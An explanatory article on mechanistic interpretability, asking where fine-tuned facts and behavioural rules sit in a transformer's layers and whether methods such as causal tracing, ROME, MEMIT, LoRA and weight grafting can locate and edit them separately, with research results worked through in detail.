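# Where fine-tuned facts and behavioural policies sit in a transformer's layers, and whether they can be edited separately

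## What does it mean to say that a behaviour sits in a layer?

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes the probability of each possible next piece of text. Its behaviour depends on numbers called weights, of which current models have billions. Developers set the weights in one long round of training, called pretraining, and usually adjust them afterwards in shorter rounds, called fine-tuning. Fine-tuning can give a model a new fact, such as who the new pope is, or a rule of conduct, such as refusing a certain kind of request or asking when a certain kind of detail is missing. Because the weights form a stack of layers that process the text one after another, one can ask how deep in the stack the fact and the rule each sit, and whether the depths differ. This matters in practice to someone who wants to correct the fact without changing the rule.

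The claim that a behaviour sits in a layer can mean different things, because researchers have several methods for locating behaviours and the methods measure different things. To understand why they can disagree, we need a rough picture of what a layer does.

### Inside a transformer

Transformers work on tokens, which can be whole words or pieces of words (*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, 2024). The model first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and then passes the vectors through its layers. GPT-3, a large model from 2020, has 96 layers.

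Each token position has its own vector, called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. At any depth, the stream is the sum of the starting vector and everything that earlier layers have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel, which does no processing itself and keeps whatever one layer writes available to all later layers unless one of them deletes it. This persistence is much of the reason it is hard to say which layer a fact or behaviour sits in.

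A layer has two parts, which act in turn. Leaving out a rescaling step, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write them as two additions:

x_mid = x + Attention(x and the streams at earlier positions)

x_out = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

The attention part consists of many attention heads working in parallel. Each head computes how relevant each earlier position is to the current one, takes a weighted sum of information from those positions' streams, and adds a transformed version of that sum to the current stream. Only heads move information from one token to another. When a model reads "What is the capital of Norvessa?", the stream at the last position contains no information about Norvessa until a head adds it.

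The MLP (multi-layer perceptron, or feed-forward part) works on one position at a time. It multiplies the stream by one matrix, applies a threshold-like function to the result, and multiplies by a second matrix. On a common interpretation, the first matrix holds pattern detectors and the second holds the vectors that the MLP adds when a detector fires. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, give an idealised example in which one unit responds to the Golden Gate Bridge, and the fact is encoded in a single large weight connecting that unit to an output that stands for "in San Francisco". In real models, a feature rarely lines up with one unit, but the same principle applies to whole directions in the vector space.

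After the last layer, one more matrix converts the residual stream at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns those scores into probabilities.

The transformer architecture doesn't reserve some layers for facts and others for rules. The same MLP could contain a detector for mentions of Norvessa's capital and another for email requests that lack a recipient. If facts and rules do depend on layers at different depths, that separation must come from training.

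### Fine-tuning and low-rank adapters

Full fine-tuning repeatedly adjusts every weight in a model to make the desired continuations of example prompts more probable. The training objective depends only on the model's output and has no term for where in the network the changes should occur, so training on even a single new fact can cause small changes throughout the network.

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced a cheaper procedure, low-rank adaptation. It leaves each original weight matrix W frozen and adds a trainable correction:

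W + (α/r)BA

If W is a d × k matrix, then B is d × r and A is r × k. The rank r is small, and the constant α scales the correction. Hu and colleagues start B at zero, so the correction is also zero and the model at first behaves exactly as it did before. Training then changes only A and B. Afterwards, one can add the correction to W and discard A and B.

*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the number of trainable parameters in the low-rank correction as the rank times the sum of the matrix's two dimensions. For a 4096 by 4096 matrix at rank 8, that is 8 × (4096 + 4096) = 65,536, or 1/256 of the 16,777,216 parameters in the matrix itself. The correction can still change every entry of W, but it can't change them all independently.

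LoRA adapters are useful for studying where a behaviour sits because researchers can attach them to any subset of the weight matrices. Full-stack adapters go into every layer, while localised adapters go into one band of neighbouring layers, such as the lowest quarter, and leave the rest of the model unchanged. At equal rank, an adapter on a quarter of the layers has only a quarter of the full stack's trainable parameters, and a fair comparison has to account for that.

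### A fact, a policy and a gate

*Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* (Ramnauth and Scassellati, 2026) uses two invented lessons that will serve as running examples. In one, the model learns that the capital of a country called Norvessa is Lumo. This is a factual association, meaning that the model can supply the object (Lumo) when given the subject (Norvessa) and the relation (capital). Since the country does not exist, the fact cannot have appeared in the pretraining data.

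In the other, the model learns to ask for the recipient when a user requests an email without naming one. This is a behavioural policy, a learned rule that links a kind of context to a kind of response. If the user asks for a thank-you email to Maya, the rule does not apply and the model should respond as usual. Policy gating is the part of the policy that determines whether the rule applies. A model that asks for a recipient every time has learned the action without the gate, and most people would say it has not learned the policy at all.

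Gating is defined functionally, as something the model has to get right. It may or may not have its own mechanism, and a single mechanism could produce both the asking and the withholding.

Ramnauth and Scassellati judge a lesson by three measures. Acquisition is whether the model gives the trained response to unseen prompts that state the same case directly or paraphrase it. Transfer is whether the response carries over to new cases of the same fact or rule. Boundedness is whether the model avoids giving the response to prompts that resemble the trained ones but fall outside the lesson.

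| Measure | Fact: Norvessa's capital is Lumo | Policy: ask for a missing recipient | Nearest term in model editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquisition | "What is the capital of Norvessa?" Lumo | "Draft a thank-you email." Ask | Efficacy |
| Transfer | "Which city is Norvessa governed from?" Lumo | "Write a follow-up note, but no recipient is named." Ask | Generalisation |
| Boundedness | "Is Norvessa's capital Merin?" No | "Draft a thank-you email to Maya." Don't ask | Specificity |

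The right-hand column comes from model editing, which changes single facts in a trained model without retraining all of it. The match is close but not exact. Editors count an edit as general if it survives rephrasing, whereas Ramnauth and Scassellati count paraphrases towards acquisition and keep transfer for cases further from the training pattern. This distinction is hard to draw for facts, since the question about where Norvessa is governed from could pass for a paraphrase. Specificity usually means that other facts stay as they were. An edited model would be specific but poorly bounded if it gave every other capital correctly and still agreed that Norvessa's is Merin.

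Boundedness also means little by itself, because a model that has learned nothing would look well bounded. A model that never learned the fact about Norvessa cannot over-apply it, and a model that never asks for a recipient cannot ask for one at the wrong moment.

### Four senses of "located"

For the email rule, suppose a six-layer model already has an attention head in layer 2 that carries a signal to the last position indicating whether the text names a recipient. The model learned this in pretraining, but nothing in its later layers makes it ask when the recipient is missing. A developer then fine-tunes the whole model on the rule, and only the weights in the layer 5 MLP change. That MLP now detects the "no recipient" signal and adds a vector that makes the model likely to ask. No real network is this tidy, but even in this example, where we know everything about how the behaviour comes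 about, we can still ask which layer it is in.

One way to locate a behaviour is to train a probe, a small separate classifier that predicts some property of the input from the model's internal vectors at a given layer. If the probe succeeds, the information is available at that layer, but the model may not use it. In our model, a probe for "recipient missing" would succeed after layer 2 and after every later layer, because the stream keeps what the head wrote. It would succeed just as well on the model before fine-tuning, which never asks for a recipient. Beckmann and Queloz raise the same worry about internal features in general. On the accounts they draw on, a feature that correlates with something represents it only if the feature also plays a causal role in producing the behaviour.

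Activation patching tests for such a role. The researcher runs the model on one prompt, replaces a chosen internal activation, and measures how much the output changes. The replacement can be an activation from a different prompt, an average over many prompts, zeros, or random noise. Causal tracing, the form best known from work on facts, uses noise. Suppose we run our model on the request for an email to Maya and swap in activations from the request with no recipient. Replacing the output of either the head in layer 2 or the MLP in layer 5 makes the model ask who the email is for. Replacing what layers 3 and 4 add has no effect. By this test, the behaviour is in layers 2 and 5.

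The result depends on what we replace, though. If we swap the whole residual stream at the last position, the answer flips at every depth from layer 2 upwards, including after layer 4, which contributed nothing. *Dynamic Weight Grafting* (Nief, Reber and colleagues, 2025) makes this objection to patching in general: a new activation overwrites everything that earlier layers put there, so the test doesn't show whether a component extracts information or merely passes it along.

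The direction of the swap also affects the result, because a component can be sufficient for a behaviour without being necessary. Suppose layer 6 had learned to do the same thing as layer 5. Spoiling layer 5 alone in a run where the model produces the question would then change little, since layer 6 would still produce it, and one might conclude that layer 5 is unimportant. But inserting layer 5's output into the Maya run would still be enough to produce the question.

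Weight grafting shifts attention from activations to the weights themselves. One takes the model before fine-tuning and the model after it, and builds a hybrid. For each weight i, with a mask γ that the researcher chooses,

θ_i = the pretrained value if γ_i = 0, and the fine-tuned value if γ_i = 1.

Grafting copies a few fine-tuned weights into the original model. If the resulting hybrid behaves like the fully fine-tuned model, those weights are sufficient for what fine-tuning added. In our case the MLP of layer 5 is sufficient, and it is the only place where the two models differ. Grafting doesn't identify the head in layer 2, although the behaviour collapses without it, because fine-tuning never changed that head. The method locates only what fine-tuning changed, with the rest of the network already in place. Full fine-tuning usually changes nearly every weight a little, so a difference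 in a layer's weights is almost no evidence that the behaviour sits there. It is more informative to test how small a part of the difference reproduces the behaviour.

Nief and colleagues also let the mask vary with token position, so the hybrid can use fine-tuned weights while it processes the word "Norvessa" and pretrained weights everywhere else. A location in a transformer includes both a layer and a token position, and a statement about layers alone leaves out the position. The simpler form of weight transplantation, which swaps whole layers or components for the entire text, doesn't distinguish between positions either.

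In the remaining sense, a behaviour sits in a band of layers if the model can learn it when the researcher trains only that band, using localised adapters. Suppose we go back to the pretrained six-layer model and train only layer 3. Its MLP receives the signal from layer 2 and could learn the same mapping that layer 5 learned before, so the training may well succeed, even though neither patching nor grafting picked out layer 3. Training only layer 1 might also work if its heads could learn to fetch the recipient's name, even though a probe at the last position finds nothing there.

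Success of this kind shows that a layer can support the behaviour, but not that ordinary fine-tuning would put it there. Failure is harder to interpret, since a higher rank or more examples might have led to success. The test may also show that what seemed to be one behaviour has separate parts, because a band of layers that is enough for learning to ask may not be enough for learning when not to. Ramnauth and Scassellati, whose method this is, present their results as a map of what interventions at different depths do, and they deny that such a map shows that the network is made of separate modules.

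## Where are facts from pretraining recalled, and is that where to edit them?

Researchers who wanted to locate facts in language models began with facts learned in pretraining, such as the one a model needs to complete "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, which shaped later work, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) argued that the model recalls such a fact in the MLPs of its middle layers while it processes the last token of the subject's name, and that rewriting one of those MLPs can change the fact. The claim about recall has held up fairly well, but the inference that a fact should be edited where the model recalls it has not.

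### Causal tracing

Meng and colleagues worked mainly with GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model from 2019 with 1.5 billion parameters. They collected 1,000 prompts that the model completed correctly and ran each one in three ways.

In the clean run, the model reads the prompt as it stands, and the researchers save the activations at every layer and token position. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the starting vectors of the subject's tokens, here those of "The Space Needle". The model loses much of the information about what the prompt concerns, and the probability of "Seattle" falls. The third run uses the same noisy input, except that at one layer and one position the researchers put the saved clean activation back and let the later layers compute as usual. The indirect effect of that activation is the probability it brings back:

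indirect effect = P(o | noisy subject, one activation restored) − P(o | noisy subject)

Here o is the correct object. Repeating the third run for every layer and position shows where restoring a single clean activation can recover the correct answer.

On average, noise cut the probability of the correct object by about 18.6 points, from 27.0% to about 8.5%. Restoring the residual stream recovered a large share of this loss in two places. One was the last token of the prompt in the upper layers, as expected, since the model's prediction comes from there. The other was the last token of the subject in the middle layers, where restoring the residual stream at layer 15 recovered 8.7 points, nearly half of the loss.

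Meng and colleagues then restored MLP and attention outputs separately to see which were responsible. At the last subject token, the MLPs recovered up to 6.6 points and attention only 1.6, while attention mattered more at the end of the prompt. They also froze the MLPs at the subject token in their corrupted state before restoring the residual stream. Restoring it in the lowest layers now had little effect, but restoring it higher up worked about as well as before, so recall depends on something the MLPs in between do to the subject's vector. Freezing attention in the same way didn't produce this difference.

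Layer 15 is only an approximate location. Restoring the output of one MLP had a negligible effect, so the MLP figures come from restoring ten neighbouring layers at once, about a fifth of the model. Some prompts also departed from the average pattern. When the prompt asked about Windows Media Player, the decisive token was "Windows", not the end of the name, and GPT-2 XL's answer about the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric did not depend on the word "Electric". Two larger models, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, had a similar early site, but attention in the first layers contributed more visibly.

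### From the subject to the answer

These models process each token using only that token and the ones before it. At "Needle", the MLPs in GPT-2 XL have no access to the words "is in downtown" that follow, so their output cannot depend on whether the prompt is about the tower's city, height or architect. They can at most retrieve properties of the Space Needle in general, and a later step has to select the right one.

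*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) describes recall as having two stages. In the first, called subject enrichment, MLPs in the earlier layers add attributes of the subject to its vector. In the second, attention heads at the last token of the prompt extract the requested attribute from the enriched vector.

The study ranked candidate tokens by their prominence in the subject's vector. In cases where the correct attribute came first in the attention output, its average rank in the subject's vector was only 999.5, so the heads must promote it over many other candidates rather than merely copy the most prominent one. A second test replaced the subject's vector with versions from earlier layers, which the MLPs had not yet fully enriched. Extraction became up to 50% less frequent but did not stop, so it depends heavily, but not entirely, on enrichment.

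If this is right, a fact from pretraining has no single location in the network, even when the model recalls it in the typical way. The association between the Space Needle and Seattle depends on MLPs at one token position and on attention heads several layers later at another. This doesn't establish what happens to facts added later by fine-tuning, which may not follow the same route.

### ROME: rewriting one matrix

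Tracing works on activations. To test whether the weights that produce those activations store the facts, Meng and colleagues developed an editing method called Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). ROME changes only W, the second matrix of a single MLP, and treats it as a store of keys and values. The key k is the pattern of detector activations at the last token of a subject, and the value Wk is the vector that the MLP adds in response.

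To move the Space Needle to Paris, one needs a new matrix Ŵ that maps the Space Needle's key k* to a new value v* and disturbs the other stored pairs as little as possible. With the existing keys as the columns of K and their values as the columns of V, the problem is to

minimise ‖ŴK − V‖ subject to Ŵk* = v*

and it has an exact solution:

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ

where C = KKᵀ and Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*).

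Λ is a column vector that points from the old value to the new one. Multiplying it by the row vector (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ gives a matrix of rank one, hence the method's name. For any key k, the edit shifts the MLP's output by Λ times the number (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk. When k is k*, the output becomes exactly v*. For other keys, C⁻¹ helps keep that number, and therefore the shift, small by giving little weight to directions that ordinary keys use heavily.

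For example, suppose keys have only two entries, C is diagonal with entries 100 and 1, and k* = (1, 1). Then C⁻¹k* = (0.01, 1). A key of (1, 0), which lies in the heavily used direction, receives about 1% of the full change, while a key of (0, 1) receives about 99%. The keys that a model stored in pretraining are unknown, so Meng and colleagues estimated C from a sample of Wikipedia text.

ROME sets the key k* to the average of the detector activations over 50 short random texts that end with the subject's name. For the value v*, it uses gradient descent to search for a vector that would make the model answer "Paris" if the MLP produced it at the last subject token. The search also penalises changes to how the model continues "Space Needle is a", so that the model still describes it as a tower. Only the formula above changes any weights. The search can be run for an MLP at any depth, and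 it accounts for how all the later layers will process the vector, which matters for interpreting ROME's success.

The edits worked well by the standards of 2022. Meng and colleagues made 7,500 separate edits to GPT-2 XL using CounterFact, a test set of false statements they had built. Afterwards, the new object was more probable than the true one for 100% of the edited prompts and 96.4% of paraphrases. On prompts about neighbouring subjects, whose facts should have stayed the same, the true object was still more probable 75.4% of the time, against 78.1% in the unedited model. Ordinary fine-tuning of a single layer also reached 100% on the edited prompts, and 87.9% on paraphrases, but only 40.4% on neighbouring subjects.

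Meng and colleagues tried ROME at different layers and token positions. Edits worked best at the last subject token, and those around layer 18 generalised best, close to the early site that tracing had found. They took this match as confirmation that the middle MLPs store facts, but they also conjectured that any one of them could store any fact equally well. If that is true, the peak of a fact's trace is little help in choosing which of these MLPs to edit.

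### MEMIT: spreading the change

ROME writes one fact at a time into one layer. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), a follow-up from the same group, introduced MEMIT, which writes many facts at once and divides the change among several neighbouring layers. It divides the change because of earlier evidence that smaller changes to the weights make edits more robust. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers and 6 billion parameters, MEMIT edits layers 3 to 8, according to *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024).

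For each fact, MEMIT first looks for a vector δ that would make the model produce the new fact if added to the residual stream at the last subject token, in the highest layer of the range. It then edits the MLPs from the lowest layer upwards so that together they produce δ. If L is the highest layer, layer l supplies 1/(L − l + 1) of the remaining change (Park and Jo, 2026, *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*). In GPT-J, layer 3 supplies a sixth of δ, layer 4 a fifth of the remainder, and so on until layer 8 supplies whatever is left. MEMIT recalculates the keys and the remainder after each layer because each edit changes the input to later layers.

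The update to each matrix is

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

where the columns of K₁ are the keys of the new facts and the columns of R are the changes that their values need. Unlike ROME's formula, this one doesn't force the matrix to return each new value exactly. It finds the best compromise between the new pairs and the old ones.

### Does tracing show which layer to edit?

ROME and MEMIT both used causal tracing to choose which layers to edit, and both worked. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether they worked because tracing had found the right layers, and rejected that explanation.

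Meng and colleagues had compared averages: the average trace of many facts with the average success of many edits. Two averages can peak in similar layers even if the trace of an individual fact has no bearing on where that fact is easiest to edit. Hase and colleagues therefore made the comparison one fact at a time, using 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J could complete. For many of these, the trace peaked in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, outside the range that ROME and MEMIT usually edit. (Hase and colleagues count layers from one, so they call MEMIT's range 4 to 9.)

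They edited each fact with ROME at layer 6, the default, and at eight other layers from the first to the last. They measured success with a rewrite score, the improvement in the probability p of the new object as a share of the largest possible improvement:

rewrite score = (p after − p before) / (1 − p before)

They measured each layer's tracing effect as the share of lost probability recovered by restoring the MLP outputs in a five-layer window around it, at the token position with the largest effect. They then fitted linear regressions that predicted the rewrite score from the choice of layer, the tracing effect, or both with their interaction.

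The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, and tracing effects alone explained 1.6%. Together they explained 94.8%. Within layer 6, facts with larger tracing effects were, if anything, slightly harder to edit (correlation −0.13). In most other layers the correlation was close to zero.

The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in ROME's rewrite scores, probably in large part because edits to the last layer go badly. The average score was above 96% at every other layer tested, which left little other variation to explain. Tracing also added little for paraphrase scores, even though these varied much more within layers. The choice of layer explained 27.9% of their variance, and adding the trace raised this only to 30.3%. These lower figures weaken the idea that the layer is what matters for every purpose, as does the result for neighbouring subjects, where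 the choice of layer explained just 1.1% of the variance in how well an edit spared them.

Tracing might be more useful for erasing the traced fact than for inserting a false one, which Hase and colleagues call error injection. They tested erasure and three other variants alongside error injection, using four methods for each: ROME, MEMIT over five layers, and fine-tuning of one or five layers with a limit on how far the weights could move.

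| Editing problem | Aim of the edit | Variance in rewrite score explained by layer, across methods | Most that tracing added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error injection | Make a false object likely | 67.7% to 94.7% | 0.2 points |
| Tracing reversal | Restore the output that the model gave for the noisy subject | 6.7% to 75.1% | 1.5 points |
| Fact erasure | Make the true object unlikely | 64.3% to 92.5% | 0.3 points |
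| Fact amplification | Make the true object more likely | 38.3% to 90.5% | 1.1 points |
| Fact forcing | Make the true object likely although the subject is noisy | 34.5% to 69.7% | 3.2 points |

Fact forcing has little practical use. Hase and colleagues included it because it resembles causal tracing as closely as an edit can. Both use the same noisy input and aim to recover the true object. Even for fact forcing, causal tracing added at most 3.2 points.

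Hase and colleagues looked separately at 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers. Adding the trace still raised the explained variance for ROME only from 92.7% to 92.9%, which is evidence against the explanation that facts are so spread out across layers that editing any layer works. The overall finding also held for a second dataset, a second model (GPT-2 XL) and a different localisation method, which set activations to zero instead of restoring them.

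Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit can succeed in a layer where the model does not seem to keep the fact because the edit overrides what the other layers contribute. They summarise the hypothesis as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Attention heads at the end of the prompt read the subject's vector from the residual stream after many layers have added to it. If ROME makes layer 5 add a strong enough push towards "Paris", the heads may extract "Paris" even though layers 16 to 20 still add their usual push towards "Seattle". ROME chooses v* by searching for a vector with this effect.

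This is close to what Meng and colleagues conjectured about the middle layers. Hase and colleagues find it puzzling, because later layers depend on the right input from earlier ones, so where information enters the stream ought to matter. Both teams cite the same 2021 paper on BERT, an older language model. Meng and colleagues cite it for the claim that exchanging layers changes behaviour little, and Hase and colleagues for the claim that swapping them arbitrarily does great damage. Much of the remaining dispute is about how interchangeable the layers are.

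Hase and colleagues interpret causal tracing as showing which representations carry the information as the model processes a prompt, whereas an editor needs to know where changing the weights would best alter the answer. They don't conclude that tracing is mistaken, and they credit it with drawing attention to the last subject token. ROME does work better there on average, although they did not test this fact by fact as they did for layers. Their evidence comes from short English prompts and models of at most 6 billion parameters.

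### The same comparison in masked diffusion models

Park and Jo studied this question in masked diffusion language models. These models start with an answer made entirely of blanks, called mask tokens, and fill them in over several steps instead of predicting the next token. Each token can attend to those before and after it, so the vector at "Needle" can contain information about the words that follow. The argument that the MLPs there must work without information about the question therefore no longer applies.

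Park and Jo traced facts in two diffusion language models, LLaDA and Dream, and in two conventional models of similar size, LLaMA-3 and Qwen2.5. In all four, restoring MLP outputs in the early to middle layers at the last subject token partly recovered the answer. The effect was weaker in the diffusion models. On facts that both models predicted with similar confidence, LLaDA's peak effect was 18% to 57% of LLaMA-3's, which suggests that recall is more spread out in LLaDA.

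Park and Jo applied MEMIT to four adjacent layers at a time, moving the window up one layer after each trial. They then ranked the windows by tracing effect and by editing success. The correlation between the two rankings, which would be 1 if they were identical, was 0.98 in LLaDA and 0.33 in Dream. In Dream, tracing effects fell off after the early to middle layers, but edits worked over a much wider range. Faulty tracing is an unlikely explanation, because two other ways of locating the fact, one using gradients and the other switching off groups of MLPs, each had a rank correlation of 0.98 with tracing in the same model.

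The correlation for LLaDA doesn't overturn the result of Hase and colleagues. It is a correlation between averages, of the kind Meng and colleagues also found, and the two averages come from different sets of facts. Neighbouring windows also share three of their four layers, which smooths the editing curve and makes a high correlation easier to obtain. But the contrast between LLaDA and Dream shows that someone with only the traces could not have known which case they were in. Park and Jo choose their editing layers by trying every window.

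The token with the largest tracing effect is also not always the best one to edit. In DiffuGPT-m, a smaller diffusion model, the effect was largest at the first token of the subject, but edits there succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 91% at the last token.

A good location is also not enough for a good edit. In LLaDA, MEMIT succeeded in 92% of cases when the new object was a single token, but in only 27% when it was four tokens. In LLaMA-3, success fell from 98% to 89%. Park and Jo traced the problem to the search for δ, which considered only fully blank answers, although LLaDA passes through partly filled answers as it writes. Including partly filled answers in the search raised success on four-token objects to 73%, with the edit still in the same layers. Some of that gain came from searching longer, which alone raised success to 39%.

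### Fine-tuning and ROME on invented facts

All these comparisons rely on guesses about what the model learned in pretraining. To avoid this, Iofinova and Alistarh (2026), in *Behemoth*, trained a tiny model (six layers, 31 million parameters) from scratch on facts they generated. In the basic setting, it learned six relations for each of 120,000 subjects, with the object of each relation drawn at random from 400 possibilities, and reached about 95% accuracy. The researchers then changed some of these facts using full fine-tuning, LoRA adapters and, for single facts, ROME.

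Editing the first layer was crucial for ROME, but fine-tuning depended much less on the choice of layer. Full fine-tuning of only the MLP or only the attention part of one well-chosen layer was enough to change one fact or ten, while the model kept its accuracy on the rest. When Iofinova and Alistarh changed ten facts at once, the choice of layer had more effect on how well the model retained the others, and the best choices were the first or last MLP or the last attention part. One layer could also be enough with LoRA adapters of rank 64 or more, whereas rank 32 generally required several.

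Activation patching picked out the first layer's MLP at the subject token, which is where ROME worked best, but it gave little indication that fine-tuning the last layers would do least harm to other facts. Its results were nearly the same for all six relations, so there was no sign that different relations occupied different layers. The comparison shows that the best layer to edit can depend on the editing method, even for the same model and facts. The layer numbers themselves shouldn't be carried over to large language models, because a six-layer model with an artificial vocabulary is a poor stand-in for one.

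In another version of the data, one relation completely determined a second, so changing the first should have changed the second. ROME changed the first in every case but the second in only 90%. Iofinova and Alistarh also fine-tuned the whole model to give the same object for the first relation whatever the subject. The model learned this but still gave the original answers for the second relation almost as before, which suggests that the training changed the output and left the underlying information in place. The choice of layers also mattered here. The second relation was less likely to follow the first when the training included the first layer's attention or the last layer's MLP.

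## Where does a fact go when it is taught by fine-tuning?

Unlike model editing, ordinary fine-tuning does not involve choosing which layer to write a fact into, so researchers have to work out afterwards where it went. Nief and colleagues did this by teaching four small models invented film casts and then swapping weights between the pretrained and fine-tuned versions of each model, one token at a time. They found that a model can retrieve a new fact in two places, at the subject's name and at the last token before the answer, and that models differ in how much they rely on each. Other studies suggest that the ability to reason with the fact depends on different layers.

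### Swapping weights in mid-sentence

Activation patching is poorly suited to finding the weights that retrieve a fine-tuned fact. Suppose a model has learned from fine-tuning that Norvessa's capital is Lumo. We run it on "The capital of Norvessa is" and, at one layer, replace the last token's residual stream with the one from the pretrained model. In an early layer, this may remove information that later attention heads use to retrieve the right information from the "Norvessa" position. In a late layer, it may remove what they have already retrieved. The answer could therefore disappear even if the weights at that layer contribute nothing. It could also survive, because later layers still use fine-tuned weights and the residual streams at earlier tokens still come from the fine-tuned model.

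Weight grafting changes the computation that acts on the residual stream rather than editing the stream directly. In the dynamic version, the mask γ_c(t) has a separate value for each component c, such as one layer's MLP, at each token position t. The researchers run the model on one token at a time, loading the chosen mixture of weights for each and storing what attention heads at later tokens will need to read. A token processed with pretrained weights can therefore still use what fine-tuned weights computed at an earlier token.

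### Enrichment and recall

Nief and colleagues built three datasets, each from 1,000 sets of film details. The first had real actors in invented films, and the second had invented actors in invented films. In the third, the casts of real films were shuffled, so learning a new fact meant overriding an old one. The researchers used templates to turn each set into five short articles and five question-and-answer examples, which gave about 10,000 training texts per dataset. They fine-tuned GPT-2 XL (48 layers), Pythia 2.8B (32 layers), Gemma 1.1 2B (18 layers) and Llama 3.2 1B (16 layers).

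The main test used a headline that names one actor and stops just before the co-star's name. In the first experiments, each token position used either only fine-tuned weights or only pretrained weights.

| Where the model used fine-tuned weights | How well it named the co-star |
|---|---|
| First actor's name only | Partly, in some models; this route was strongest in GPT-2 XL |
| Last token only | Fairly well in Gemma and Llama, much less well in GPT-2 XL and Pythia |
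| Both | Nearly as well as the fully fine-tuned model |
| Everywhere except these two | Almost never, in all four models |
| Everywhere except the last token | Almost never, except in GPT-2 XL |

The route through the actor's name is called enrichment. Fine-tuned weights add information about the co-star to the vector at the name, and pretrained weights can later extract it, much as they extract facts from pretraining. The route through the last token is called recall. In recall, pretrained weights process the name, so its vector contains nothing from the new training, but fine-tuned weights at the end of the prompt can still produce the co-star. In Gemma, recall alone reached about 53% accuracy.

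In the headline experiment, the last token is also the preposition that expresses the relation, so recall might have depended on that word rather than its position. In a check using questions that ended in some other word, the last token mattered just as before.

Nief and colleagues conclude that either route can be enough and that the model needs at least one of them. But the bottom row of the table shows that three of the four models could barely recall the fact with pretrained weights at the last token, even though every earlier token, including the actor's name, had been processed with fine-tuned weights. On this headline, enrichment without fine-tuned weights at the last token seems to have been a real alternative only in GPT-2 XL.

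The scoring was also lenient. An answer counted as correct if the first token of the right name was among the model's five most probable next tokens. The researchers chose this measure because grafted models often give high probability to common words such as "the", and because a name like Robert can begin with several different tokens. They report that stricter or looser cut-offs changed the scores but not the pattern. However, they print five random examples for Gemma with only the last token grafted, and although four count as correct, the right name came first in only one. In another of the four, Gemma gave "John" a probability of 90% and the correct "Uta", in fifth place, 0.8%. A grafted model that passes this test may therefore still usually give the wrong name.

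The results were similar for all three datasets. This surprised the researchers, since one might expect a model to handle a fact that contradicts its pretraining differently from a fact about people it has never encountered. The results were weaker under more realistic conditions. Each route did less well by itself when the researchers trained more gently and mixed in unrelated text to limit forgetting. The pattern also appeared, but more weakly, when Gemma learned from Wikipedia articles about films released after the model.

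### Which weights do the recalling?

Recall at the last token could depend on attention, MLPs or both. The last step of attention has its own matrix, the output matrix O, which turns the information that the heads gather from earlier tokens into the vector they add to the residual stream.

To separate these, Nief and colleagues used a known weakness of language models. A model trained only on "A starred with B" generally fails to complete "B starred with". They trained one copy of each model on casts in both orders and another on casts in one order only, with, say, Werner Herzog always before Nicolas Cage. The one-way copy has learned how such sentences work but lacks the pairing in the tested direction. Grafting weights from the two-way copy into the one-way copy at the last token shows which weights supply that pairing.

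In Gemma and Llama, grafting the attention output matrix (O) and the MLPs worked nearly as well as grafting all of the attention weights and the MLPs, and most of the effect came from the last quarter of the layers. Grafting the MLPs without O lowered accuracy by 29% in Gemma and 41% in Llama. Good recovery needed both the MLP matrix that detects patterns and the one that writes the response, although the researchers had expected one of them to matter more.

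A second experiment built a hybrid from three models: the pretrained model, a task-trained copy that had learned from texts of the right form about other actors, and a relation-trained copy that had learned the casts used in the test. At the last token, in the upper half of the layers, the hybrid took the attention output matrices (O) and the MLPs from the relation-trained copy, and the rest of attention from the task-trained copy. At the first actor's name, it used only pretrained and task-trained weights, so no weights that had learned the tested casts processed the name.

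The hybrid still reached 63% in Gemma and 34% in Llama with task-trained attention at the name. Also taking O from the task-trained copy there improved the result, whereas task-trained MLPs at the name added little to what grafting at the last token achieved alone. In Gemma at least, much of the pairing between two actors can therefore be in O and the late MLPs, while attention contributes a general skill that it could have learned from any cast list.

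Earlier work on facts from pretraining found that disabling attention damages extraction more than disabling MLPs. This is compatible with the grafting result, because disabling attention removes the general skill of extracting facts along with any particular fact, while grafting leaves the skill in place. But the late location was found in two models, of 16 and 18 layers. GPT-2 XL and Pythia had much weaker recall to begin with. The four models differ in too many ways, including their attention mechanisms and training data, for the comparison to show why. The researchers suspect that attention in newer models is better at extracting a relation from an unenriched name.

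### Does fine-tuning move knowledge upwards?

Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *L2-LoRA*, report what sounds like the same result on a larger scale. They compared Llama2-7B with versions fine-tuned for mathematics (MetaMath-7B) and programming (CodeLlama-7B), and concluded that fine-tuning shifts task knowledge from lower layers to higher ones.

They used a modified form of causal tracing. A worked solution to a mathematics problem has no single subject to obscure and no single object to recover, so they added noise to randomly chosen tokens and summed the effect over every token y_t of the correct output:

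effect of an activation = Σ_t [P(y_t | noisy input, activation restored) − P(y_t | noisy input)]

They averaged each layer's effect over many problems and expressed it as a share of the total. The largest shares were in the lower layers in Llama2-7B and in higher layers in the fine-tuned models.

This is weak evidence about where a single new fact would go. MetaMath learned a skill from 395,000 examples, and the trace covers everything involved in writing a solution, including arithmetic and wording. Because each score is a share of the total, the upper layers' scores could rise only because the lower layers matter less than before. The base model's scores also come from solutions it might never have written itself. Finally, restoring a hidden state restores whatever earlier layers had put there, which is why Nief and colleagues grafted weights instead.

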